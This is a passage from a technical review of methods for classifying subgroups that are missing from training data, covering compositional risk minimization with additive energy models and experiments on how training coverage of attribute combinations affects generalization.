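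To make the classifiers differ, To and colleagues trained each one on a different random, class-balanced part of the validation set. They also added a penalty for prototypes of the same class that resemble each other. They tested the method on two versions of the network, one of which had longer training and stronger random changes to the images. Worst-group accuracy, in %, was:

| Training | Living-17 | ImageNetBG | NICO++ |
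|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0 | 76.8 | 35.0 |
| ERM with prototypes | 54.0 | 87.9 | 50.0 |
| Longer ERM | 53.3 | 86.4 | 33.3 |
| Longer ERM with prototypes | 63.0 | 88.1 | 50.0 |

The best Living-17 score, 63.0%, is not directly comparable with ERM's 27.7% in SubpopBench, because To and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50, while Yang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Pretrained ResNet-50s have usually learned from ImageNet, which includes the target subclasses. Pretraining probably explains most of the rise in ERM's score from 27.7% to 48.0%. The prototypes themselves added 6.0 points to one network and 9.7 to the other.

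On ImageNetBG, which tests ordinary objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, most of the improvement came from longer training with stronger image augmentation. This raised ERM from 76.8% to 86.4%, and prototypes then added only 1.7 points.

The NICO++ result is weak evidence of how the method performs on absent groups. To and colleagues used the same data splits as SubpopBench and trained the prototypes on the full validation set, which contains the 23 pairs missing from the training set. The score may also rest on very few test images, since one more correct answer out of six would account for the rise from 33.3% to 50.0%.

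Living-17 therefore provides the best evidence for the method, since its validation set contains only source subclasses. The extra validation data alone cannot explain the gain. When To and colleagues trained three conventional ensembles on the same features and validation images, worst-group accuracy was between 34% and 47%, lower than longer ERM training alone achieved.

The size of the gain is less certain because it depends on a setting that controls how quickly the probabilities fall with distance. Across the four values that To and colleagues tried, worst-group accuracy on Living-17 ranged from 55.3% to 63.0%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 87%. The improvement over longer ERM could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points, and worst-group accuracy is measured on only 100 photographs.

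## How an unseen combination can be predicted from its parts

The methods compared so far make no assumption about what images of a missing group look like, so their accuracy on that group depends on what the network happens to learn from the others. Mahajan and colleagues' *compositional risk minimization* (CRM) adds an assumption about how the bird and the background combine. If this assumption holds, the three Waterbirds groups in the training data determine the fourth.

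### Adding and subtracting groups

The assumption concerns $p(x \mid z)$, the distribution of images $x$ within a group $z$, such as waterbirds on land. Its logarithm must be a sum of one term per attribute, plus a constant that does not depend on the image:

$$\log p(x \mid z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i) - \log Z(z).$$

Each $E_i$ is an *energy*, a number that is low when the image fits the attribute value $z_i$. In Waterbirds, one energy measures how badly the image fits "waterbird" and another measures how badly it fits "land background". The constant $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A distribution of this form is called an *additive energy distribution*.

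Adding energies works like a logical "and", since an image is likely in the group only if it fits both the bird and the background. Each energy can be almost any function of the whole image, so the pixels themselves need not be a sum of bird pixels and background pixels. For example, an object's shape, size and colour do not simply add up at any pixel, but three separate detectors could still each contribute a score.

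The missing Waterbirds group then follows from simple arithmetic. Its energy is the energy for (waterbird, water), plus the energy for (landbird, land), minus the energy for (landbird, water). "Landbird" and "water" each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. For the distributions, this means

$$p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water}) \; p(x \mid \text{landbird, land})}{p(x \mid \text{landbird, water})}.$$

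Everything on the right-hand side is a group with training images.

The two-number example used earlier to test reweighting shows this at work. Its four groups have their means at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and waterbirds on land, at $(-1, -1)$, are missing from training. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the energy is half the squared distance to the mean. At the point $x = (-1, -1)$, the squared distances to the three seen means are:

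| Group | Mean | Squared distance from $(-1,-1)$ | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | $(-1, +1)$ | 4 | + |
| Landbird on land | $(+1, -1)$ | 4 | + |
| Landbird on water | $(+1, +1)$ | 8 | − |

The sum is $4 + 4 - 8 = 0$, which is the squared distance from this point to the missing mean. The same calculation works at every other point because a squared distance is a sum of one term per coordinate.

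Recovering the missing group changes the predictions. If the three seen groups are equally common, the best classifier for them gives the point $(-1,-1)$ a 47% probability of being a waterbird. Adding the fourth group with the same share as the others raises that probability to 88%. Accuracy on the missing group rises from 46% to 84%, the same as on the other three.

Multiplying and dividing the distributions of the seen groups can produce a peak in a new place. A mixture of those distributions could not, because most of its probability would be near the three seen means.

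### Which cells can be recovered

The same arithmetic works for some missing cells of a larger grid but not for others. To state which, Mahajan and colleagues write each attribute value as a *one-hot vector*, a list of zeros with a single one. "Waterbird" is $[1,0]$ and "landbird" is $[0,1]$; "water" is $[1,0]$ and "land" is $[0,1]$. A group is the two lists joined together, so a waterbird on land is $[1,0,0,1]$. Write $\sigma(z)$ for this vector. The *discrete affine hull* of the training groups is then the set of all combinations $z$ for which

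$$\sigma(z) = \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \alpha_{z'} \, \sigma(z'), \qquad \sum_{z'} \alpha_{z'} = 1.$$

The weights $\alpha_{z'}$ may be negative. For the missing Waterbirds group they are $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$:

$$[1,0,0,1] = [1,0,1,0] + [0,1,0,1] - [0,1,1,0].$$

Mahajan and colleagues proved that if the true distributions have additive energies, a model of the same form that exactly matches every training group also matches every group in the hull.

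For two attributes, a drawing can show without algebra whether an unseen cell is in the hull. The classes go in one column and the backgrounds in another, and a line joins each class and background that occur together in training. The unseen cell is in the hull exactly when a path of lines connects its class to its background. In Waterbirds, the path for waterbirds on land runs from waterbird to water to landbird to land. The cells along a path enter the sum with alternating signs, so the contributions of the classes and backgrounds between the two ends cancel.

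Consider a made-up grid of four animals and four backgrounds, with half of the cells in the training data:

| | Grass | Sand | Snow | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | seen | seen | | |
| **Cat** | seen | seen | | |
| **Bear** | | | seen | seen |
| **Fox** | | | seen | seen |

Every animal and every background occurs in training, but none of the eight empty cells can be recovered, because no path leads from dogs or cats to snow or rock. Suppose we add any function of the image to the energies for "dog" and "cat" and subtract it from those for "grass" and "sand". The sum stays the same in every seen cell, so the model fits the training data equally well. But the energy for a dog on snow changes, and the training data cannot determine which version is right. Mahajan and colleagues use this argument to prove that a model can fit all the training groups perfectly and still be wrong outside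 the hull.

One more seen cell, a cat on snow, joins the two blocks and brings the other seven within reach. A dog on rock then takes five cells:

$$\text{dog, sand} - \text{cat, sand} + \text{cat, snow} - \text{bear, snow} + \text{bear, rock}.$$

In practice, a long path is likely to give a worse estimate than a short one, because each cell on it adds its own error.

The arrangement of the seen cells can matter more than their number. Seven cells that form one full row and one full column are enough to predict the whole grid, but the eight cells in two blocks are not enough to predict any unseen cell. In general, predicting the whole grid for two attributes with $d$ values each requires at least $2d - 1$ seen cells. With $m$ attributes, the minimum is $m(d-1) + 1$ combinations, for example one combination and all those that differ from it in exactly one attribute.

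The 23 pairs missing from NICO++ are all in the hull as long as each of the 60 classes appears in at least one context, because the other 337 pairs provide more than enough connections between classes and contexts.

### How many random combinations are enough

Someone who collects data in the field cannot always choose the combinations. Mahajan and colleagues therefore asked how many are needed if they come up at random. They proved that, when $d$ is large enough, the hull contains all $d^m$ combinations with a probability above $1 - 1/c$ after

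$$2c\,(md + d \log d)$$

random draws. With five attributes of ten values each and $c = 10$, this is about 1,460 draws for a grid of 100,000 combinations, with a 90% chance of success. A slightly different version of the bound in the paper's appendix gives about 1,660.

Both numbers are higher than necessary. The same proof shows that the average number of draws needed is at most about 166, and the factor of ten comes from a general inequality that turns this average into a 90% guarantee. With well-chosen combinations, the minimum is 46.

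For two attributes, the bound is usually useless. With ten values each and $c = 10$, it requires about 860 draws, but the grid has only 100 cells. The bound falls below the size of the grid only once each attribute has about 140 values. The path rule is more useful here, because 40 cells picked at random from the 100 connect all the classes and backgrounds about 90% of the time.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM on artificial data with 100 to 2,500 combinations of two attributes. When trained on a fifth of the combinations, it predicted the first attribute with about 90% accuracy, within ten points of its accuracy when trained on all of them. With seven to nine two-valued attributes, a tenth of the combinations was enough to stay within ten points. The data came from an additive energy distribution, so these experiments test the algorithm and the counting argument, but not whether real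 images follow such a distribution.

### Other theories of additive parts

The idea that parts contribute separately is older than CRM. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, applied it to the quantity a model predicts. They studied functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own part of the input. Such models can extrapolate to unseen distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which rules out features that always move together in training. The two-block grid shows why that matters. Whether the animal is a dog or cat always agrees with whether the background is grass or sand, so the data cannot separate the two effects. For features with a finite number of values, Dong and Ma's condition also requires a connected graph, and Mahajan and colleagues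 extended this result by working out exactly which cells are within reach.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that a model with an additive decoder can generate sensible images of unseen combinations of hidden factors, without labels for those factors. A *decoder* turns a short list of hidden factors into an image, and an additive decoder produces one partial image per factor and adds them up. Their experiments confirmed that additivity was crucial.

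A third theory allows the parts to combine in ways other than a sum. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023), the output is $C(\psi_1(z_1), \ldots, \psi_n(z_n))$, where $\psi_i$ processes part $i$ and $C$ combines the results. The learner must know $C$ in advance, and the training data must vary enough to determine each $\psi_i$, which can be hard to check. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) tried to connect its image-generation method to the theory, but could not show that its data varied enough and so offered no guarantee.

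Mahajan and colleagues argue that additive decoders are too restrictive for classification because they tie each combination of factors to a single output. An additive decoder would produce only one image for "waterbird on land", whereas the additive energy distribution that CRM assumes can cover many photographs of waterbirds on land. However, CRM needs attribute labels, which additive decoders do not.

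The guarantee for CRM also assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly. Netanyahu and colleagues proved a result that allows for errors, but for a different kind of model, which predicts the product of two vectors, one computed from each part. If training covers three blocks of a two-by-two design, the error on the fourth is at most $64\,(M/\sigma)^4$ times the error bound on the other three. $M$ limits the length of the vectors, and $\sigma$ is larger when the training data vary in every direction the vectors use. A small training error therefore limits the error on the missing block, but the factor can be very large.

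### The algorithm

The most direct way to use the additive assumption is to learn $p(x \mid z)$ for each training group and then add and subtract, but this is impractical because $Z(z)$ is an integral over all possible images. CRM instead trains a classifier in three steps.

**Train an additive classifier.** A network turns the image into features, and its last layer outputs one energy for each attribute value. NICO++, with 60 classes and six contexts, needs 66 energies for its 360 groups. The score of a group is

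$$-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i) + \log p(z) - B(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the group's share of the training data and $B(z)$ is a learned number, the *bias*, which takes the place of $\log Z(z)$. The network learns to predict the whole group, bird and background together, with the usual cross-entropy loss.

**Extrapolate the bias.** Training cannot fit $B(z)$ for a missing group, so CRM calculates a new bias for every group, seen or unseen, as an average over the $n$ training images:

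$$B^{\star}(z) = \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(-\sum_i \hat{E}_i(x_j, z_i)\big)}{\sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} p(z') \exp\big(-\sum_i \hat{E}_i(x_j, z'_i) - \hat{B}(z')\big)}.$$

The numerator measures how well image $x_j$ fits group $z$, and the denominator how well it fits the training data as a whole.

CRM replaces the prior $p(z)$, each group's share of the training data, with the shares expected at test. If the test shares are unknown, it treats all groups as equally common. It then turns the scores into probabilities and adds those for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land to get the probability of "waterbird".

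The result is the best possible classifier for the test data if the additive assumption holds, the classifier is perfectly trained, the test shares are right, and all test groups are in the hull.

The second step is a form of importance weighting. The ratio of group shares is infinite for a missing group, but CRM uses ratios for single images. These stay finite because Mahajan and colleagues assume that every image has some probability, however small, in every group. This assumption is reasonable in the two-number example, where the groups overlap a good deal, but photographs of different groups may overlap very little. The average could then depend on a few training images that resemble the missing group, the problem Kouw and Loog describe for very large weights.

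The sample code in the paper's appendix does not follow these steps exactly. At test time it uses the learned bias instead of the extrapolated one, and it adds scores where it should add probabilities. The written algorithm is therefore the better basis for an implementation.

### Scores with one group missing

Mahajan and colleagues also ran CRM in their experiments with deleted groups. The next table shows its worst-group accuracy (in %), averaged over the deletions, and that of the best of seven other methods. It also shows CRM without the second step, and CRM when no group is deleted:

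| Dataset | CRM | Best other method | CRM with learned bias | CRM, no group deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.7 | 77.3 | 55.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 81.8 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 73.4 | 68.2 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI | 58.7 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 67.9 | 65.7 | 52.4 | 70.0 |
| NICO++ | 40.3 | 37.3 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

For NICO++, the training set lacks the same 23 pairs in every column, and the last column only restores their validation images.

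CRM has the highest average on every dataset, but its lead is clear only on some. On Waterbirds the lead is 1.4 points, about the size of the standard error. On NICO++ it is 3.0 points, less than the standard error of 4.3. The lead is largest on CelebA, at 14 points over Group DRO, and about two thirds of it comes from the case where blond men are left out of training. In that case CRM reaches 88.0% and the next best method reaches 55.3%.

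CRM is also more consistent across deletions. When waterbirds on land are missing, it reaches 83.7%, while ERM reaches 38.3%. When landbirds on water are missing, supervised logit adjustment scores 78.7% and CRM 73.0%, though both scores vary by several points between runs. On CelebA, CRM scores at least 73% for every deletion, while every other method falls below 56% for at least one.

The hardest case for CRM is MultiNLI when the group deleted from training is neutral sentence pairs with no negation words. CRM's worst-group accuracy falls from 74.7% with no group deleted to 31.0%, which is still far above Group DRO's 1.7% in the same test.

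Using the learned bias instead of the extrapolated one lowers worst-group accuracy by 9 to 28 points. The learned bias for the missing group stays near its initial value, so the group's score is too high or too low by an arbitrary amount. The energies may describe the missing group well, but the classifier still needs the correct bias to compare it with the other groups.

Assuming equal group shares in the test set matters just as much on some datasets. When Mahajan and colleagues kept the extrapolated bias but used the actual group shares of the CelebA test set, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%. On Waterbirds, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by only 3.5 points. Knowing the true shares therefore doesn't help protect the rarest group.

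These variants show that the last two steps are needed. Because none of them removes the additive structure, they don't show how much of CRM's lead comes from having separate energies for the class and the attribute.

### Five attributes

Separate energies should help more when there are more attributes. To test this, Mahajan and colleagues added three labels to CelebA: eyeglasses, hats and earrings. Together with hair colour and gender, these make 32 groups. They again deleted one group at a time and measured worst-group accuracy, in %:

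| Method | One group deleted | No group deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Group DRO | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervised logit adjustment | 33.0 | 26.3 |
| Logit correction | 34.3 | 52.0 |
| CRM | 63.2 | 73.7 |

CRM leads by 28.9 points, about twice its lead with two attributes. But it also leads by more than 20 points when no group is missing, so much of its advantage here probably comes from handling rare groups better. CRM's last layer learns only ten energies, and every image of a person in a hat helps to train the energy for "hat". The other methods treat the four attributes besides hair colour as a single attribute with 16 values, which hides what the groups have in common.

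The scores are also very noisy. In the last column, the two logit methods have standard errors of about 26 points over three runs. This would be expected if the worst group had only one or two test images, since a single prediction could then change its accuracy by 50 points or more.

### When the parts interact

Additivity fails if being on land changes how waterbirds look in a way that it doesn't change how landbirds look. Suppose waterbirds on land are hard to recognize because they usually sit with their feet hidden. In the two-number example, this might move their mean from $(-1, -1)$ to $(0.5, -1)$, closer to the landbirds. CRM would still predict a mean of $(-1, -1)$, and its accuracy on waterbirds on land would fall from 84% to 31%.

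This mistake could not be detected from the training data. Any three distributions that give every image some probability can be written in the additive form, so a two-by-two grid with one cell missing always fits the assumption perfectly, whether or not it holds for the missing cell. The assumption does determine a choice between the shape rule and the shape-and-water rule, which no weighting of the training groups could do.

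A larger grid allows a check if it has more seen cells than the minimum. In the four-by-four example, each block of four seen cells has one more than the minimum. A researcher can hide the dogs on sand, predict them from the other three cells of the block, and compare the prediction with the real images. However, an accurate prediction for dogs on sand does not guarantee an accurate one for dogs on snow.

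The experiments with deleted groups are checks of this kind, and their results vary by dataset. With blond men deleted from CelebA, CRM's accuracy is within a point of its accuracy with all groups present, which suggests hair colour and gender contribute almost separately to the features the network learns. The low MultiNLI score may mean negation interacts with the meaning of a sentence, since the effect of "never" depends on what it negates. It may also mean the network learned poor energies from the remaining groups.

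Evidence from other models also suggests that some pairs of attributes are harder to separate than others. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) withheld combinations of two attributes in several datasets of simple objects. Almost no type of network handled new combinations of shape and size in any dataset that had both. Other pairs, such as object colour and scale, may be easier in principle because colour does not affect the outline, but the study did not test whether failures of additivity explain the differences between pairs.

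The interaction is easiest to see in a method that applies the same arithmetic to everyday objects. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, wanted to recognize pairs such as "sliced bread" that have no training images. They used CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. For each pair seen in training, they calculated a *residual* $r$, the average vector of its images minus the vector of its caption. They then estimated the missing one as

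$$\tilde{r}_{\text{sliced bread}} = r_{\text{sliced tomato}} - r_{\text{fresh tomato}} + r_{\text{fresh bread}}.$$

Adding this to the caption vector for "sliced bread" gives a first estimate of the vectors CLIP produces for images of sliced bread. The method averages over all available trios of seen pairs and refines the result with a small trained network.

Each residual consists of an effect of the attribute, an effect of the object, and an interaction $\varepsilon$ between them. If the interactions were zero, the estimate would be exact. Otherwise it misses the true residual by

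$$\varepsilon_{\text{sliced tomato}} - \varepsilon_{\text{fresh tomato}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fresh bread}} - \varepsilon_{\text{sliced bread}}.$$

Slicing a tomato exposes wet flesh and seeds, while slicing a loaf exposes dry crumb, so this error is probably not zero. Averaging over many objects may reduce the first three terms but cannot supply the last, which is specific to sliced bread.

Liu and colleagues measured how close their estimates came to the real images of 400 unseen pairs from MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.29 for the caption alone and 0.54 for the refined estimate. The parts therefore carry information about the whole, but much is still missing. The accuracy gains were smaller, with the method's best accuracy on unseen pairs 1.5 to 3.4 points above that of the strongest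 competing method on three datasets.

The path rule also applies here. Each trio is a path of three cells. Longer paths could in principle reach more pairs, but Liu and colleagues do not use them. If no trio exists, their method uses other states of the same object instead, such as burnt or frozen bread.

### Missing labels and new values

CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training image, which Mahajan and colleagues name as a key limitation. They suggest combining CRM with existing methods that can infer an unlabelled attribute from the errors of an ordinary model, but they did not test this.

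Even with perfect labels, CRM cannot handle an unseen subclass. The one-hot position for "Dalmatian" is zero in every training image, so no weighted sum of the training vectors can make it one. The network therefore cannot learn an energy for "Dalmatian" from the training data or derive one by adding and subtracting other energies.

The same is true of all the target subclasses in BREEDS. Replacing the breed label with attributes such as coat pattern could make it possible to predict the Dalmatian from its parts, but someone would have to label all the training images with those attributes. If the only spotted animals in training were cats, the prediction would also depend on spots contributing to the image of a dog in the same way as to the image of a cat.

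## What grids with held-out cells show about training coverage

Deleting a group from a dataset such as Waterbirds also changes the number of training images and the balance between the classes. Researchers can avoid these side effects by building a grid with plenty of images for every combination of attribute values, then leaving some cells out of training while every value still appears in other cells. With a larger grid, they can also vary *coverage*, the share of combinations that appear in training, and measure how accuracy on the held-out cells changes.

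### Early grids

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) built grids of object categories and viewpoints. One had six kinds of toy vehicle photographed from six directions, and another had computer-rendered images of five car models from five ranges of angles. The networks started from random weights and had to predict both the category and the viewpoint.

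Madan and colleagues held out one cell from each row and column of the grid, so each category was missing exactly one viewpoint and each viewpoint was missing exactly one category. From the remaining cells, they drew training sets of the same size that covered increasing numbers of combinations. Accuracy on the held-out cells rose substantially as the number of combinations grew, even though each combination had fewer images. Accuracy on new images of the seen combinations fell somewhat because the images in each category were more varied.

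A year later, the "composition" splits of *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* held out one corner of a grid with five or more attributes. The study trained over 2,000 models with 17 methods, on simple shapes, photographs of objects on a robot arm and generated faces. All the methods performed poorly, and scores dropped significantly on the more realistic images. These results from 2020 and 2021 did not establish how much coverage a network needs, which later experiments measured more closely.

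### A network that has seen six cells of nine

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe a grid by two numbers. Each of two attributes has $n$ values, and each value appears in training with $k$ values of the other attribute. Training therefore covers $nk$ of the $n^2$ cells, and coverage is $k/n$. The seen cells form a diagonal band that wraps around at the edge. With $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, the grid looks like this:

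| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | seen | seen | | |
| **Square** | | seen | seen | |
| **Triangle** | | | seen | seen |
| **Star** | seen | | | seen |

Other properties, such as position, vary freely within each cell and have no labels. The datasets include dSprites (hearts of different sizes and orientations), Shapes3D (rendered objects of different sizes and hues), coloured MNIST (handwritten digits in ten colours), PUG (rendered animals against different backgrounds) and FSprites, a set of abstract shapes made for the study. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained from random weights, with a separate output layer for each of the two attributes.

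With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, the network's accuracy on new images of the six seen cells was close to 100%. On the three unseen cells of coloured MNIST, its accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%. The loss was often much smaller for the other attribute, and in every dataset at least one of the two attributes lost little accuracy, from 3% for orientation in FSprites to 17% for object hue in Shapes3D.

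A fall of 78% leaves digit recognition at about 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The layout of the grid can explain this. Each colour appears in training with only two of the three digits, so it seems to rule out the third, which is the right answer in every held-out cell. A network that uses colour as evidence about the digit will therefore do worse than guessing. The shape-and-water rule fails on waterbirds on land for the same reason.

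Higher coverage makes colour a weaker false clue to the digit. If each colour appears with $k$ of $n$ digits in the training set, knowing the colour provides $\log_2(n/k)$ bits of information about the digit there. That is 0.58 bits for two of three digits, but only 0.15 bits for nine of ten.

The six seen cells are connected under the path rule. If the attributes contribute additively, they contain enough information to predict the other three, so the network's failure comes from how it learns rather than from a gap in the data.

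Uselis and colleagues chose the training epoch with the best accuracy on the test cells. They did this to show the networks at their best, but nobody can choose an epoch this way without examples from the absent group. All their accuracies on unseen cells are therefore biased upward, which strengthens the evidence from failures on small grids and weakens the evidence from successes on larger ones.

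### More combinations or more images

Accuracy on unseen cells improved when Uselis and colleagues raised the number of values, the number of combinations per value ($k$), or both. Adding values helped even when $k$ stayed the same, although this lowers the share of cells seen in training. Accuracy therefore depends on more than that share.

More images of the same cells helped much less. With four times as many training images, accuracy on unseen cells was still 60–80% below accuracy on seen ones. However, this test used $k = 1$, so each shape came in only one colour and the two labels always agreed. A network could not learn which of the two properties is the shape from any number of such images. A repeat on MPI3D, the photographs of objects on a robot arm, is better evidence because it used $k = 2$. More images of the seen cells did not help there either.

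Two experiments from 2026 compare the coverage of training data with its quantity, in different tasks. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about rendered scenes with several objects. In CLEVRTex, one of their three visual worlds, shape, size and material define 192 possible objects. They reserved 20% of these objects for testing and trained on scenes made from 80%, 40% or 20% of the 192.

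In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied drawing instead of recognition. They trained diffusion models from random weights to draw simple objects with a requested shape and colour. A program then checked whether both were right.

Here are three results in which the number of training images stayed the same, or nearly so, as coverage grew. The tasks are too different to compare between rows:

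| Task | Training images | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming digit and colour (Uselis and colleagues) | 60,000 | 66.0% at 40% coverage, 95.1% at 80% |
| Questions about CLEVRTex scenes (Kapl and colleagues) | 40,000 | 55.4% at 20% coverage, 70.3% at 40%, 85.4% at 80% |
| Drawing four shapes in eight colours (Sethi and colleagues) | about 15,000 | 38.4% at 25% coverage, 89.6% at 50%, 100% at 75% |

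These experiments and the category and viewpoint grids of 2020 show that adding new combinations to the training set helps more than adding images of old ones. Nearly all of Kapl and colleagues' models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with 40,000 from the next most varied one.

Quantity still matters when there are few images. On MOVi-C, another of Kapl and colleagues' visual worlds, coverage made little difference until the training set had more than about 8,000 images. Sethi and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding images per combination, but even their smallest training sets had 208 images per combination. A training set with only five might well benefit from more.

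Kapl and colleagues also confirmed the trade-off Madan and colleagues had seen. As coverage decreased, accuracy rose on familiar combinations but fell on new ones. A developer who compared two training sets by ordinary validation accuracy could therefore pick the one that generalizes worse.

### Linear factorization

To find out what changes inside a network as coverage grows, Uselis and colleagues looked at its features. The features have a *linear factorization* if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per attribute value:

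$$u_{(\text{blue, square})} = u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}}.$$

Suppose the features are points in a plane, with red circles at $(0,0)$, red squares at $(1,0)$ and blue circles at $(0,1)$. Linear factorization then requires blue squares to be at $(1,1)$. A last layer trained on the three seen cells would separate squares from circles by whether the first coordinate is above 0.5, so it would classify blue squares correctly.

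Suppose the network instead puts blue squares at $(0.2, 1)$. The same last layer classifies them as circles. A new last layer trained on all four cells could still separate the shapes with a slanted line, so the features still distinguish the shapes, but not along the boundary the old last layer learned.

To measure how close real features come to a sum, Uselis and colleagues used

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - u_{a(x)} - u_{b(x)} \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \bar{f} \rVert^2},$$

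where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $u_{a(x)}$ and $u_{b(x)}$ are the vectors for its two attribute values, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all images. The score is 1 if every feature vector is exactly the sum of its parts. Anything else that the features encode, such as the object's position, lowers it. For this reason, the researchers reported it only for networks that they had trained from scratch on the two attributes.

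They describe three phases as coverage grows:

- At very low coverage, even a new last layer trained on all cells identifies the attributes less than 80% of the time, and the network's own accuracy on unseen cells is at chance level.
- At moderate coverage, a new last layer is right about 100% of the time, while the network's own last layer reaches 60–80% on unseen cells.
- Above about 75% coverage, $R^2$ exceeds 0.8 and accuracy on unseen cells exceeds 90% on most of the datasets.

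The boundaries are approximate. The main text starts the middle phase at 25% coverage, but the summary of the same results starts it at 10%.

In the middle phase, as in Santurkar and colleagues' retraining test on BREEDS, the features are better than the network's answers suggest.

It is less clear that linear factorization causes the better generalization. Both increase with coverage, so they would rise together even if neither affected the other. A test of causation would have to change how linearly the features factorize while keeping the training cells the same.

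### How many combinations are enough

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the features have an exact linear factorization, two combinations per attribute value are enough to learn a linear classifier that labels every unseen cell correctly. The proof also assumes that the vectors for different values are almost all linearly independent, which can fail when an attribute has many values.

The proof treats each seen cell as an equation. For example, the average features of red circles must equal $u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{circle}}$. There are $2n$ unknown vectors and, with $k = 2$, $2n$ equations. Once the vectors are known, the features of any unseen cell are the sum of its two attribute vectors.

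The paper states that the $2n$ equations are independent, but one of them follows from the others. In the grid of shapes and colours above, adding the equations for the first cell of each band and subtracting those for the second cell gives zero, whatever the vectors are. The remaining freedom is to add a constant to every shape vector and subtract it from every colour vector, which doesn't change any of the sums. So $2n - 1$ cells are enough, the same minimum as for Mahajan and colleagues' additive energies.

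The other correction, which matters more in practice, is that two combinations per value are enough only if the seen cells are connected. The diagonal band in the proof is connected because it forms a single loop through all the values. The two separate blocks in the earlier grid of animals and backgrounds also have two seen cells per value, but they are not enough because the blocks aren't connected to each other.

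The result assumes that the features are already linear for the unseen cells as well, so it does not mean that a network trained on two combinations per value will generalize. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed such features only at high coverage. The grid with $n = 3$ and $k = 2$ has two combinations per value but still produced the 78% fall.

The diffusion models provide a more practical estimate. Sethi and colleagues trained them on 12 combinations of grid size and coverage, always with about 15,000 images. The table shows the six settings with the fewest seen cells relative to the grid's size. It also gives the smallest number of cells that could connect the grid, which is the number of shapes plus the number of colours minus one:

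| Shapes | Colours | Seen cells | Minimum to connect | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 38.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 89.6% |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 23 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 15 | 100% |

The other six settings all reached 100% accuracy. Sethi and colleagues summarize the results by the average number of colours in which each shape appears. Accuracy is near 40% with an average of two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

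The path rule may also explain these results, though they did not test this. In two of the three worst settings, there are too few seen cells to connect the grid. In the third, there is only one more than the minimum, so a random draw can easily leave the grid in separate pieces. The models with 16 colours and 16 seen cells were still right 59% of the time, which suggests that a network's inductive bias can fill some of the gaps.

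The data are too noisy to decide between these explanations. In the first row, the standard deviation over three training runs is as large as the average, and the 100% in the fifth row comes from a single run.

The choice of missing cells seems to matter little once enough cells are present. Sethi and colleagues tried five random choices of the 16 seen cells in a grid of four shapes and eight colours (50% coverage). Four of the models were right on every held-out combination, and the fifth reached 87.5%. A random half of a grid this size is nearly always connected if every value appears in it.

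*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building a held-out combination from parts that a trained diffusion model has already learned, but the method starts from an example image of that combination.

### Near and distant combinations

With three or more attributes, held-out combinations can differ in how much they resemble the training data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* measures this resemblance with a *compositional similarity index* $c$, where every test image shares at least $c$ attribute values with the most similar training image.

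In a dataset with three attributes (size, color and shape), small blue cubes could be the held-out combination. With $c = 2$, only small blue cubes are missing from training, which still includes small red cubes. A network can then succeed by treating "small cube" as a single property, without separating size from shape. With $c = 1$, the training set has no small cubes, no blue cubes and no small blue objects, so the network has to recognize each property separately.

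An older test protocol withholds combinations of two attributes at a time and trains each model anew for every pair. With six attributes, that takes 15 training runs per model. The new protocol withholds combinations of all the attributes together and needs only one run.

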